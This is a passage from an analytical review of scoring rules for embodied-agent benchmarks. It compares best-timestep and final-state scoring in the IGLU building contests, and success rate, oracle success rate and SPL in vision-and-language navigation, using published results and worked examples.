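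Other sources on the contest don't resolve this question. The introduction to the code repository for IGLU's 2021 environment covers installation and includes a warning against using it for the 2022 contest, but it doesn't cover how CodaLab calculated the scores. A publication list at LIACS, Leiden University's computer science institute, includes a paper for "IGLU '21" by Naszadi, van der Meer, Kim and Manggala. All four also co-wrote the contest report by Kiseleva and colleagues, and their affiliations suggest that they were the winning team. The paper's title, *Learning to Ask Timely Questions in a Collaborative Grounded Language Understanding Task*, suggests that it addresses a different problem, because the silent Builder couldn't ask questions.

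No rescoring of the 2021 entries is known. The closest comparison is a baseline table for the next contest, in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* repository, which lists an F1 of 0.039 for a random agent. That is about a tenth of the 2021 winner's completion rate of 0.365, but the tasks, the formula and the agent had all changed along with the timestep rule, so the difference can't measure the effect of any one change. Rerunning the two leading entries on the 2021 tasks and recording the score after every timestep would show how the rule affected their results. Running the unmodified random agent as well would show how much of the winner's 0.365 came from knowing the colours.

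### What the judges preferred

Some evidence also favours the winner. After the main contest, Kiseleva and colleagues had three judges compare the two leading agents. In each comparison, both agents were given a partly built structure, the conversation that had led to it and an instruction that hadn't yet been carried out. The judges read the instruction, watched a video of each agent's response and voted for the one they thought had done better, without knowing which agent was which.

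Hybrid Intelligence received 88% of the votes on average. The organisers had intended a larger comparison. They had announced a human evaluation of the top three agents in the call for participation and had asked for at least five people in the proposal. The report doesn't give the number of instructions.

It does report a Krippendorff "disagreement score" of 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far judges agree beyond chance, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, so it is unclear whether 0.56 measures agreement or disagreement. The two readings give similar results. With 88% of votes on one side, two votes drawn at random differ about 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). If 0.56 is alpha, any two judges disagreed on about 9% of instructions, which is 44% of the chance level. If it measures disagreement, they disagreed on about 12%, which is 56% of that level.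 The three judges would then have split two to one on roughly 14% of instructions under the first reading or 18% under the second, and agreed on the rest.

The preference was therefore fairly consistent, which is evidence against the suspicion that the scoring rule put the worse agent first. The votes are less informative about how good the winner was, because the judges had to choose one of two videos, and an agent can be chosen without carrying out the instruction. If the instruction is to build a row of three blue blocks, an agent that scatters blue blocks will look better than one that stands still or places red ones, even though it hasn't built a row either.

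The judges may also have rewarded the same things as the automatic score. Block colours are easy to see in a video, and the winning agent's only skill was getting them right. A video also shows the whole episode, so a judge can give credit for a promising structure that the agent later took apart, much as best-timestep scoring does. Showing judges pictures of the final structures instead would have avoided this second problem. Asking them to rate whether each agent had carried out the instruction would have shown whether the agent they preferred had succeeded or had only failed less badly than the other.

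## IGLU 2022 and later building benchmarks: scoring the finished structure

In their plan for the second IGLU contest, Kiseleva and colleagues switched from the maximum score over timesteps, which had favoured random behaviour, to the score of each episode's last state. They also added a stop action, replaced the simulator and collected new tasks. By the end of the contest they were scoring only the changes an agent had made and giving larger tasks more weight. Apart from the new tasks, these decisions concerned how episodes were run or scored, and each affects the score an agent can get without being able to build.

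### The last snapshot and the stop action

Under the new rule, the program calculates F1 from a snapshot of the building zone at the end of the episode. The stop action gives an agent some control over when the episode ends, but the agent isn't told how much time is left. In the image-based version of the contest, the agent received a picture, the conversation, a compass reading and a count of its blocks, but no clock. Unless it had a memory and could count its own timesteps, it couldn't tell timestep 10 from timestep 499.

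A random agent could also score quite differently on the same tasks depending on whether it can choose the stop action. Suppose stopping is a fifteenth action beside the fourteen basic ones, and the agent draws evenly from all fifteen. It then stops after 15 timesteps on average, and only about one episode in 1,000 lasts longer than 100, so the agent does very little. A random agent that never stops has time to place dozens of blocks.

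Skrynnik and colleagues trained the contest's baseline agent to declare when it had finished each block. A language module predicts the structure from the conversation, fixed rules convert it into a list of single blocks to add or remove, and a control network works through the list. The network has an extra action that means "this block is done". In training, it received a reward of 1 for choosing that action correctly and a penalty of 0.05 for choosing it at the wrong time. They counted a training episode as a success only if the agent put the block in the right place and then declared it done.

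This teaches the agent to recognise that it has followed its own list, but the list may be wrong, so the agent doesn't learn to recognise a correct structure.

### Scoring only the agent's changes

Many of the new tasks began with a partly built structure. Annotators received a world from the earlier conversations, built freely in it for one minute and then described what they had done, so each instruction covers only that minute's changes. Comparing whole zones would therefore have given an idle agent credit for blocks that were already there.

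The metric in the retrospective by Kiseleva and colleagues avoids this by comparing only changes. Let *c* be the number of changes the agent made, *r* the number it had to make and *k* the number it got right. The score is then

F1 = 2*k* / (*c* + *r*)

For an idle agent, *c* and *k* are both 0, so F1 is 0. (The algorithm that Mohanty and colleagues print divides by the number of changes made, so a program that follows it needs a special case for an agent that made none.)

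The table compares the two methods on a target of ten blocks, six of which are in place at the start. Wrong blocks stand in cells that the target leaves empty, and the program doesn't shift the structure to improve the match.

| What the agent does | F1, whole zone | F1, changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0 |
| Adds one right block | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Adds two right and two wrong blocks | 0.80 | 0.50 |
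| Adds four wrong blocks | 0.60 | 0 |
| Breaks all six starting blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Adds all four right blocks but breaks one old one | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Adds all four right blocks | 1 | 1 |

Under whole-zone scoring, the idle agent scores higher than an agent that tries and fails, and only 0.05 lower than one that does half the job with two mistakes. This gives designers some reason to make an unsure agent do nothing. Scoring only the changes removes that reason and spreads out the scores of agents that get something done.

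It also gives different kinds of failure the same score. An agent that demolishes the starting structure scores 0, as does one that leaves it alone, although the person who gave the instruction would hardly see these as equal. Until an agent has made a correct change, mistakes don't lower its score, so guessing can only help. After the first correct change, each mistake lowers the score again.

The alignment search could weaken the metric further. The algorithm of Mohanty and colleagues first isolates the agent's changes, then finds the position where they best match the target. Suppose the instruction is to put a red block beside a blue tower. If the algorithm can slide the changes horizontally, a red block on the ground at the far side of the zone scores 1, because the tower is no longer part of the comparison. Under whole-zone scoring, sliding the red block into place would also move the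 tower out of place. An agent that can interpret only colours, like the 2021 winner, would do well on such tasks. If the metric did not allow shifts, as another passage in the same paper suggests, the red block would have to be beside the tower to score 1.

*IGLU Gridworld* (Zholus, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the new simulator, described an earlier design. Each contest task was a chain of steps that began with an empty zone, with no starting blocks to give credit for. The environment moved on to the next step only when the agent had solved the current one, so an agent stuck on the first step would never have reached the others. In the evaluation that the retrospective describes, each step is a separate task with its own starting world, and an agent can fail one and still attempt the next.

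### Larger tasks count for more

The plan for 2022 set out a plain average over all tasks. The retrospective instead gives an average weighted by the number of blocks to add or remove in each task. Suppose an agent scores 1 on a task that needs one block and 0.2 on a task that needs nine. The plain average is 0.60. The weighted average is (1 × 1 + 9 × 0.2)/10, or 0.28.

Giving larger tasks more weight makes luck matter less, since an agent acting at random is far more likely to complete a one-block task than a nine-block task. But a few large tasks can then decide the ranking. An agent that follows short instructions perfectly and fails on long ones will score poorly, even if people mostly give short ones.

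According to Mohanty and colleagues, the evaluation used 96 tasks, and each entry attempted every task twice. All 192 episodes had to finish within 60 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor. If the episodes ran one after another and each lasted the full 500 timesteps, the agent had to complete about 27 timesteps per second. A slow agent could therefore use the stop action to save time, as well as to protect a good structure.

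### A complete structure still ends the episode

The 2022 rules kept automatic completion, so an agent had to decide when to stop only if its structure was incomplete. For complete structures, final-state scoring in IGLU therefore gives the same result as any-step success. Suppose a task needs one block, and a random agent has an independent 0.1% chance at each timestep of producing exactly the right world. Over 500 timesteps it succeeds in 39% of episodes, and each of these scores 1. If every episode ran to the limit and only the final state counted, the agent would succeed in 0.1% of episodes.

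The weighting reduces this effect. If the same agent also scores 0 on a four-block task, its plain average over the two tasks is 0.20, but its weighted average is 0.08. The bias towards lucky agents that the organisers wanted to remove could therefore remain in the smallest tasks, which have the least weight in the average.

Neither the plan nor the retrospective defines "complete". The environment's reward counts matching blocks and ignores surplus ones. If the completion test does the same, an episode can end while useless blocks are still standing. A random agent with ten blocks in the zone, including the one block the task needs, would then stop with an F1 of 2/11, or 0.18. That score is low, but the program would still have picked a favourable moment for the agent to stop.

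Most episodes in 2022 probably never reached a complete structure. In the organisers' early tests, their control network was given the target instead of a description. It placed or removed a single block correctly in almost 90% of attempts but finished only 25% of whole structures. If each block succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the chance of completing a 13-block structure is about 25%. In the contest, the agents also had to work out the target from text. The agents therefore had to decide when to stop in most of the episodes that determined the ranking.

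An evaluator could remove the asymmetry by letting every episode run until the agent stops or time runs out. A reasonable defence of automatic completion is that a live Architect would also say "that's it" on seeing the finished structure, but the Architect might say the same on seeing nine blocks out of ten and no sign of progress.

### The 2022 results

Fifteen teams made 382 submissions to the building task. Kiseleva and colleagues report these results for the top three and the baseline:

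| Team | Submissions | Average episode length | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | 89 | 391 | 0.264 | 0.331 | 0.254 |
| FelipeB | 18 | 283 | 0.153 | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Chuang | 31 | 294 | 0.138 | 0.303 | 0.156 |
| Baseline | – | 281 | 0.134 | 0.256 | 0.150 |

Happy Iglu trained one network to choose actions directly from the instruction and the picture. The team built the F1 score into the reward and, according to Mohanty and colleagues, also used it to tune the agent and choose the best version. The organisers' choice of metric can therefore shape how an agent is trained and selected. Training on the final structure's score gives an agent an incentive to preserve what it has built correctly, which training on the maximum score doesn't.

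The other two teams kept the baseline's control network and replaced its language module. FelipeB's new module raised BLEU, which measures word overlap between predicted and correct building commands, from 0.3 to 0.95, but F1 rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. The BLEU figure may be too high, since the team's validation set included altered copies of training examples. Chuang used a video model to generate all the blocks at once, treating each horizontal layer of the structure as a frame.

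Putting the winner's average precision and recall into the F1 formula gives 0.294 instead of 0.254. This difference is expected because the program calculates F1 for each task and then averages the scores. That average can't be higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall, and it is usually lower because an agent's precision and recall vary from task to task.

It is unclear which column of the results table is precision and which is recall, because the algorithm that Mohanty and colleagues print swaps the two names. If the table uses the normal names, FelipeB's agent made roughly half as many changes as the tasks required, and a third of those were right. If it uses the names in the algorithm, the agent made roughly twice as many changes as required and got about 15% of them right.

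Episodes were limited to 500 timesteps, so the baseline's average length of 281 means that at least 44% of its episodes ended early. For Happy Iglu, the minimum is 22%. Completed structures can't easily explain this, since each would have scored 1 and pulled the average F1 well above 0.150, unless nearly all of them were in small tasks with little weight. The agents therefore probably chose to stop in many of these episodes. The winner acted for about 100 timesteps longer than the others, so final-state scoring didn't simply reward stopping soonest.

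Some of the ranking could be due to chance. If we assume that single-episode scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and that the 192 episodes are independent, the difference between two entries has a standard error of about 0.03. Happy Iglu's lead of 0.076 is about two and a half times that. FelipeB's lead of 0.022 over Chuang and Chuang's lead of 0.006 over the baseline could easily be luck. Uneven weights make the scores noisier than this estimate, but the comparisons are more precise because every entry was scored on the same tasks.

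On AIcrowd's leaderboard, the entries below second place fall into two groups. Entries three to eight score between 0.138 and 0.156, close to the baseline's 0.150. Some of them may be the baseline with small changes or none, in which case their spread shows how much the score varies by chance. Entries nine to fifteen score between 0.022 and 0.053.

Changing which timestep is scored does not prevent every exploit. The organisers disqualified two further entries that had replaced the baseline's control network with a hand-written script. According to the retrospective, the script moved the agent into a corner, where the edge of the area fixed its position, and then built the blocks with a fixed sequence of actions, without looking at anything. The rules in the plan had allowed rule-based agents, but the organisers objected that these exploited a special feature of the simulator.

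Unlike a random agent, such a script leaves a good structure standing and would score equally well under either timestep rule. But it bypasses the seeing and navigating that an embodied benchmark is supposed to test. An experiment by Skrynnik and colleagues provides an estimate of its likely advantage. On data from IGLU, the baseline's language module reached an F1 of 0.204 with its trained control network and 0.270 with a perfect builder. Perfect building would therefore have raised the score by about a third, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the text.

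### A random agent at 0.039

Zholus and colleagues published the clearest figures for a random agent in the 2022 environment, in a table that also appears in AIcrowd's guide to the baseline code. The table groups tasks by the skills they require. "Flying" structures have blocks that hang in the air, and "tricky" ones have hidden blocks or blocks that must be placed in a set order. The row for the language module appears to score the structure the module predicted, before any building.

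| F1 | Flat | Tall | Flying | Tricky | Diagonal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language module | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.295 | 0.242 | 0.313 |
| Full baseline | 0.290 | 0.243 | 0.233 | 0.251 | 0.161 | 0.258 |
| Random agent | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.039 |

An agent that leaves 41 blocks standing, one of which matches a ten-block target, gets an F1 of 0.039. The random agent scores about the same on every kind of structure, but the baseline's score varies a lot. The baseline scores almost eight times as much as the random agent on flat structures and less than four times as much on diagonal ones. Overall, chance could explain at most about 15% of the baseline's score.

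Zholus and colleagues don't specify which timestep they scored. If they scored the last one, the random agent could have scored considerably higher at its best timestep, and we can't learn anything about the bias from the table. If they scored the best one, a random agent scored very low on these tasks even with the maximum. They published the table in the same period as the plan that dropped the maximum, which makes the last timestep more likely but doesn't prove they used it.

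The random agent's set of actions is also uncertain. The paper lists fourteen actions, one of which places a block. In a reply on the contest forum, Zholus described a separate control with three settings: do nothing, place a block or break one. An agent that chose evenly among those three would try to place a block about 167 times in 500 timesteps, compared with about 36 times if it chose evenly among the fourteen.

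The tasks came from the 2019 collection of dialogues between two people building in Minecraft. Zholus and colleagues trained the language module on this collection and evaluated the agent on all of its tasks, without mentioning holding any out. The baseline's score of 0.258 may therefore be too high. The random agent wasn't trained on the dialogues, so its score doesn't have this problem.

The guide to the code describes a different language module from the one in the paper, but the scores in the two are identical to the third decimal, so the guide's table was probably copied from the paper and describes the earlier agent. Mohanty and colleagues direct readers to the code on AIcrowd's GitLab server, where it is named iglu-2022-rl-mhb-baseline, and the organisers kept another copy on GitHub. AIcrowd announced the release in *New Multitask Hierarchical Baseline for RL Task and additional $1,500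 prizes*, writing that the agent "fully solves the IGLU RL task". This must mean that it handles every stage from text to blocks.

Versions of this baseline have published scores of 0.258 on the 2019 dialogues, 0.204 on IGLU's own data and 0.150 on the hidden contest tasks. This range is wider than the gap between first and second place in the contest. Some of the difference comes from the tasks and some from changes to the agent and the metric. The seven lowest contest entries scored about the same as the random agent did on the 2019 dialogues, which suggests that they were no better than chance, but nobody has published a random agent's score on the contest tasks or on IGLU's own data.

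The random agent's 0.039 can't be compared with the 2021 winner's 0.365 either, because the metric, simulator, tasks and agent all differ. Zholus and colleagues write that their baseline performed better than any 2021 entry, but they give no scores for those entries. The baseline's 0.258 is lower than the winner's published 0.365, so they must have based the claim on some other comparison. The organisers published only the final score of each 2022 run, but could have measured the effect of the timestep rule by publishing the best score as well.

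### Live games without automatic completion

The organisers also wanted to know whether the score agreed with people's opinions. On its contest page, AIcrowd called this the "ultimate goal" of the planned tests with human players, although only the automatic score would decide the prizes. Mohanty and colleagues ran these tests on Greenlands, a platform that connects a person in Minecraft with an agent in the IGLU simulator.

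The person types an instruction as the Architect, and the agent acts until it reaches a maximum number of steps or decides that its turn is over. The two repeat this until the person ends the game, either because the structure is finished or because the agent is stuck in a state it can't recover from. Completion isn't detected automatically, so the agent has to recognise when its turn is over, and the person has to judge the structure as it stands.

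Each participant played the same task with two of three agents (Happy Iglu's, FelipeB's and the baseline) and chose the better one. Over 45 such comparisons, Happy Iglu's agent beat FelipeB's 10 to 7 and the baseline 7 to 6, and the baseline beat FelipeB's agent 9 to 6. Mohanty and colleagues see a correlation between these preferences and the F1 scores but warn that it may not generalise.

The evidence for a correlation is weak. FelipeB had a higher F1 score than the baseline, but the players ranked it lower. The games neither confirm nor contradict the F1 ranking, because none of the three results would be surprising if the agents were equally good. In 17 tosses of a fair coin, one side or the other comes up at least 10 times in 63% of cases.

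The players' comments are more informative. No agent completed a task. All three sometimes ended a turn without doing anything, even after a clear instruction. An agent without a stop action can't fail this way. Happy Iglu's agent tended to partly follow the first instruction and then act at random. When one player asked it to correct three blue blocks it had placed in the wrong orientation, it "started building and destroying blocks randomly".

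Final-state scoring would have counted this damage, which best-timestep scoring would have ignored. But in the contest, neither rule would have revealed this weakness, because the single-instruction tasks didn't test how an agent responds to a correction. The agent that led the contest and most often pleased its players still became erratic once the conversation continued.

### A limited supply of bricks

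At least one building benchmark used final-state scoring before 2022. *Simultaneous Navigation and Construction Benchmarking Environments* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a simulated robot that moves around a grid and drops bricks to reproduce a design, which it receives instead of a verbal instruction. The robot sees only the area around it, and each move covers an unpredictable distance, so it easily loses track of where it is. It also can't pick up a brick after dropping it.

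The score is intersection over union, the number of bricks the structure and the design share divided by the number of bricks in either. With *m* matching bricks, *b* bricks in the structure and *t* in the design, this is *m*/(*b* + *t* − *m*). Han and colleagues calculate it from the grid at the end of the episode.

The robot receives exactly as many bricks as the design contains, and an episode ends when it has used them all or made the maximum number of moves. In the three-dimensional version, the episode also ends if the robot has walled itself in. There is no stop action, but the robot can preserve a good structure by continuing to move without dropping bricks. Dropping the last brick ends the episode whether or not the structure is correct, so the program never has to check the structure to end an episode, which avoids the asymmetry in IGLU's rules.

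The supply of bricks also limits how much a robot could gain from best-timestep scoring. Suppose the design has ten bricks, and the robot places four correctly and then six wrongly. Its best score is 4/10, or 0.40, and its final score is 4/16, or 0.25. In the worst case, the robot gets a share *x* of the design right without a mistake and wastes all the remaining bricks. The gap is then

*x* − *x*/(2 − *x*)

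This gap reaches its maximum of 0.17 when *x* is about 0.59. No robot in this benchmark can have a larger one, however erratic it is. In IGLU, by contrast, an agent can place nine out of ten blocks correctly, for an F1 of 0.95, and then break them all. A designer who has to score the best timestep could therefore reduce the bias by limiting how many blocks an agent may place and restricting their removal, but the agent then couldn't correct a mistake or use temporary supports.

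Han and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning methods, a hand-written policy and human players. They ran each trained agent 500 times on every fixed design and 2,000 times on changing designs, and reported the lowest score as well as the average. The lowest score is a hard test for an agent that relies on luck. The hand-written policy beat the learning methods on most tasks. It averaged 0.948 on fixed one-dimensional designs and 0.995 on changing ones, but scored below 0.4 on changing three-dimensional designs.

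Their baselines don't include a random or idle agent. An idle agent would score 0 on an empty site, but a random one's score isn't obvious, particularly for a solid design that fills much of the grid. Most of the learning methods did so badly on the changing three-dimensional designs that Han and colleagues doubt the methods learned anything useful. A random agent's score would have shown whether the methods had.

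Han and colleagues found that penalizing wrong bricks during training can discourage an agent from building. When they tried the penalty in two dimensions, the robots moved around more and dropped fewer bricks, especially on hollow designs, where a brick is more likely to land in the wrong place. Performance improved when they removed it. Their reward in two and three dimensions gave the robot 5 for each correctly placed brick and subtracted nothing for a wrong one, even though wrong bricks lower its final score.

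## Navigation: passing the goal or stopping at it

Navigation researchers faced the same choice of scoring rule before IGLU, and many now publish both results. In instruction-following navigation, an agent must follow written or spoken directions through a building it hasn't seen before. The usual main score, the success rate, counts an episode as a success only if the agent stops near the goal. The oracle success rate also counts episodes in which the agent comes near the goal and then walks on.

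### One route under both rules

Let *d*(*i*, *t*) be the agent's distance from the goal after timestep *t* of episode *i*, and let *T* be the last timestep of that episode. With *N* episodes and the usual threshold of 3 metres,

success rate = (1/*N*) × Σ [*d*(*i*, *T*) ≤ 3 m]

oracle success rate = (1/*N*) × Σ [min over *t* of *d*(*i*, *t*) ≤ 3 m]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The first formula is end success and the second is any-step success, so the oracle success rate is never below the success rate.

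Suppose the goal is 10 metres down a straight corridor, and each move takes the agent 2.5 metres. The agent walks past the goal and stops 5 metres beyond it, as in the fourth row of the table. The other rows show what it would have scored by stopping elsewhere. The last column shows a third score, success weighted by path length (SPL), which also accounts for the route's length.

| Where the agent stops | Distance walked | Success | Oracle success | Contribution to SPL |
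|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m short of the goal | 7.5 m | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| At the goal | 10 m | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 m beyond it | 12.5 m | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 m beyond it | 15 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At the goal, after turning back from 5 m beyond it | 20 m | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The distance measure also matters. Wang and colleagues write both formulas with the straight-line distance, which ignores walls, so a robot that walks down a corridor could earn an oracle success for a goal in the room next door without entering it. Measuring along the shortest walkable path avoids this.

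### Why the agent has to stop

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, a test with 21,567 written instructions for routes through 90 real buildings. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints, about 2.25 metres apart, where a camera recorded the surroundings. The average route is 10 metres long, and most routes lead into another room. Every route starts at least 5 metres from its goal, so an agent that doesn't move scores zero on both measures.

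Anderson and colleagues required the agent to end the episode itself. They considered stopping part of the task because it demonstrates understanding and lets the agent do something else at the goal. They added the oracle score to separate recognising the goal from reaching it. They note that Misra and colleagues had used the same kind of evaluation in work on instructions for a world of blocks.

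Their random agent turned in a random direction, moved forward five times and stopped. Five was a good choice because the shortest routes in the data take four to six moves. The table compares this agent with people and with agents trained by "teacher forcing" or "student forcing". Under teacher forcing, the agent follows the correct route throughout training, while under student forcing it follows its own choices and learns the best next move from each position it reaches.

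| Agent | Buildings | Average path | Success rate | Oracle success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Validation, unseen | 9.77 m | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| Teacher forcing | Validation, unseen | 10.67 m | 19.6% | 29.1% |
| Student forcing | Validation, unseen | 8.39 m | 21.8% | 28.4% |
| Random | Test | 9.93 m | 13.2% | 18.3% |
| Student forcing | Test | 8.13 m | 20.4% | 26.6% |
| People | Test | 11.90 m | 86.4% | 90.2% |

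The agent trained with teacher forcing walks further and has the higher oracle success rate, while the agent trained with student forcing has the higher success rate. The differences are small, but the pattern recurs in later work.

The random agent scored well above zero even when only the final position counted. It came within about 7 percentage points of the trained agent's success rate on the test without using the instruction. A random baseline is therefore still necessary with final-state scoring, particularly when a designer can tune the random agent to the typical route length.

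This random agent also gained only 5 or 6 points from the oracle rule, because it stopped after five moves. An agent that kept going could gain far more. The buildings average 117 viewpoints each. An agent that visited them all would have an oracle success rate of 100%. If it then stopped at a random viewpoint, and four of the 117 were within 3 metres of the goal, its success rate would be 3.4%.

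In 2018, some navigation tests ended an episode, and counted it as a success, as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal. A working group on navigation research advised against this in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), because "the agent must not merely stumble upon the goal". The group recommended that navigation tests should include a special action, which could be called DONE, and that evaluators should judge the agent's position when it chooses that action, not at a more favourable earlier time.

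Under their recommendation, an episode without this action is a failure even if the agent came close. This is stricter than the success rate formula above. An agent that happens to be at the goal when time runs out satisfies the formula, but it hasn't shown that it can detect when it has reached the goal. IGLU's 2022 rules were less strict than the recommendation, since an agent could score without using the stop action.

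The working group also suggested a much smaller target, with a default threshold of twice the width of the agent's body, or 0.4 metres for the simulated agent in its standard scenarios. A circle with a radius of 3 metres covers 28 square metres, about 56 times the area of one with a radius of 0.4 metres. The houses behind Room-to-Room have about 23 square metres of floor per room, according to the working group's figures, so coming within 3 metres of the goal may require little more than entering the right room.

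### Success weighted by path length

A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight to the goal from one that searches the whole building first. For their main score, the working group therefore proposed

SPL = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*(*i*) × *ℓ*(*i*) / max(*p*(*i*), *ℓ*(*i*))

Here *S*(*i*) is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, *ℓ*(*i*) is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and *p*(*i*) is the distance the agent walked. SPL is 0.5 if the agent succeeds in half its episodes and always takes the shortest path, or if it succeeds every time but walks twice as far as necessary. If it succeeds half the time and walks twice as far as necessary, SPL is 0.25. The maximum in the denominator prevents an agent from scoring more than 1 by stopping just short of the goal, as in the first row of the corridor example.

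SPL gives a low score to an agent that finds the goal by exhaustive search, even if it recognises the goal when it gets there. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the agent walks 250 metres before stopping at the goal, the episode scores only 0.04. However, every failed episode scores zero, whether the agent gives up after 5 metres or wanders for 500.

The shortest path is also a demanding standard, because finding it can require a map that the agent doesn't have. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Qi and Wu, 2023) lists human results that show how much this depends on the instruction. In Room-to-Room, where the instruction describes the route, people had a success rate of 86% and an SPL of 76%. In REVERIE, where the instruction describes only an object to find, they had a success rate of 82% but an SPL of 54%. SPL therefore penalises some necessary exploration as wandering.

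### Recent gaps between the two rates

An agent can get better at reaching goals without getting much better at stopping there. In *NavQ*, Xu, Gong and Mu (2025) added a model to an existing agent, DUET, that predicts what the agent might see further along in each possible direction. They tested it on REVERIE and on SOON, which has longer descriptions and routes. All the buildings in the table were new to the agents.

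| Test | Agent | Success rate | Oracle success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVERIE, validation | DUET | 46.98% | 51.07% | 4.09 |
| REVERIE, validation | NavQ | 53.22% | 60.47% | 7.25 |
| REVERIE, test | DUET | 52.51% | 56.91% | 4.40 |
| REVERIE, test | NavQ | 53.29% | 60.39% | 7.10 |
| SOON, validation | DUET | 36.28% | 50.91% | 14.63 |
| SOON, validation | NavQ | 39.09% | 58.79% | 19.70 |
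| SOON, validation | GOAT | 40.35% | 54.69% | 14.34 |
| SOON, validation | AZHP | 40.71% | 56.19% | 15.48 |

On the REVERIE test, NavQ raised the oracle success rate by 3.48 points but the success rate by only 0.78 points. Anyone who saw only the oracle rate would greatly overestimate how many more errands the agent completes. On SOON, NavQ ranks first of these four agents by oracle success and third by success.

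Xu and colleagues also replaced the model's predictions with the correct information about what lay ahead. On the REVERIE validation buildings, this raised the success rate to 59.27% and the oracle success rate to 65.38%, which still left a gap of 6.11 points. Knowing more about the building helped the agent choose where to go, but it didn't solve the problem of stopping at the goal.

Wang and colleagues measured both rates on a real wheeled robot in ten places, including a library, a café and a garden. They ran 100 episodes with each of two systems. The first chose intermediate destinations from panoramic pictures and used a laser scanner to reach them. The second turned pictures from one forward-facing camera directly into movements.

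| Result | Panoramic system | Single-camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 22% |
| Oracle success rate | 67% | 27% |
| Success rate, strict | 37% | 17% |
| Episodes with a collision | 7% | 51% |

The panoramic system came within 3 metres of the goal but ended up outside that range in 16 episodes, compared with 5 for the single-camera system. The lower count doesn't show that the single-camera system was better at stopping, because collisions ended about half of its episodes and the robot could not continue past the goal in those.

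The strict score also requires the final position to fit the instruction. If the robot must stop once it is out of the door, it fails by stopping just inside, even if it is within 3 metres of the goal. Fourteen of the panoramic system's 51 successes failed under the strict score.

Stopping was especially hard when the instruction gave no clear cue to stop. Wang and colleagues included 20 instructions that expressed an intention, such as a tired person asking to go to bed, and 10 that required the robot to turn back. The robots often passed through the right area and kept going until they ran out of steps. On the instructions to turn back, the panoramic system never succeeded, and the single-camera system succeeded twice.

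The oracle measure also has a weakness with instructions of this kind. A robot told to go to the refrigerator and return to the living room may pass the intended end point on its way out. It would then score an oracle success even if it never turned back.

### Going back to a goal the agent has passed

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao and colleagues found that the oracle success rates of four leading agents exceeded their actual success rates by about 7 to 9 points on Room-to-Room and 2.9 to 4.4 points on REVERIE. They tried to turn oracle successes into real ones by searching an agent's finished route for the viewpoint that best fits the instruction. Their method doesn't change how the agent chooses its moves.

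At each viewpoint, the method uses 36 pictures, covering 12 directions at three camera angles. It combines the three angles with the instruction, compares directions and viewpoints along the whole route, and then scores how likely each viewpoint is to be the goal. Zhao and colleagues compare this to finding the moment in a video that matches a written description.

The results for DUET in unseen Room-to-Room validation buildings were:

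| Version | Average path | Success rate | Oracle success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET alone | 13.94 m | 72% | 81% | 60% |
| With the new method | 14.65 m | 75% | 81% | 60% |
| With the route cut off at the chosen viewpoint | 11.95 m | 75% | 79% | 65% |

The method closed a third of the 9-point gap. Unlike oracle stopping, it used only what the agent had already seen. The average path became slightly longer, presumably because the agent had to walk back. SPL stayed at 60%, so the additional successes roughly offset the longer paths.

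The SPL of 65% in the last row overstates what a robot could do. It leaves out the part of the route after the chosen viewpoint, but the method examined that part before choosing, and a robot would have to walk it to do the same.

Going back works well in navigation because walking past a goal doesn't damage it. A navigating agent only has to return to the right place, whereas a building agent that has broken a good structure has to rebuild it. The oracle success rate is therefore the highest this method can achieve, and it would get there if it always chose the right place to return to. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when the route never passed the goal.

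### An unusual definition in VLNVerse

The benchmark paper *VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines oracle success in a way that seems to contradict its name. In an appendix, it counts an episode as an oracle success if the shortest path from the agent's *final stopping position* to the goal is shorter than a threshold, for example 3 metres. The paper describes this as a measure of "recoverability".

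Taken literally, this definition makes the oracle success rate another final-state score. The ordinary success rate requires the agent to issue a stop command within the threshold distance, so the oracle rate could be higher only because of episodes where the agent ended near the goal without issuing the command.

The published results make this reading unlikely. One agent, which received a photograph of the target area as well as an instruction, had a success rate of 42.55% and an oracle success rate of 77.13%. Its average distance from the goal at the end was 4.85 metres. If 77.13% of its episodes had ended within 3 metres of the goal, the remaining 22.87% would have had to end at an average distance of at least

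(4.85 − 0.7713 × 3) / 0.2287 = 11.1 metres

People given the same kind of route walked only 10.23 metres on average from start to finish. The agent's failures would therefore have had to end further from the goal than a typical episode begins. That is possible for an agent that walked 54.5 metres on average, but the usual definition explains the numbers more easily, because an agent that walks that far has many chances to pass the goal and leave.

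Lin and colleagues also list the oracle success rate among the established metrics and don't mention changing it. One of the colleagues, Qi Wu, also co-wrote the Room-to-Room paper and *Mind the Gap*, which both use the closest point on the route. The definition Lin and colleagues give is therefore probably a wording mistake, though only the evaluation code could confirm this.

### A diagnosis or a headline score

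Researchers often use a large gap as evidence that an agent has trouble stopping. A useful way to express it is as the share of failed episodes in which the agent had passed the goal:

(oracle success rate − success rate) / (100% − success rate)

This gives the largest share of failures that better stopping could have prevented on the same routes. The table shows it for several tests. All took place in validation buildings except the robot trials and the test of VLN-BERT, an agent that Lin and colleagues took from another simulator and trained further in their own. Its figures assume the usual definition of oracle success.

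| Agent and test | Success rate | Oracle success rate | Failures that passed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent, Room-to-Room | 16.3% | 22.0% | 7% |
| Student forcing, Room-to-Room | 21.8% | 28.4% | 8% |
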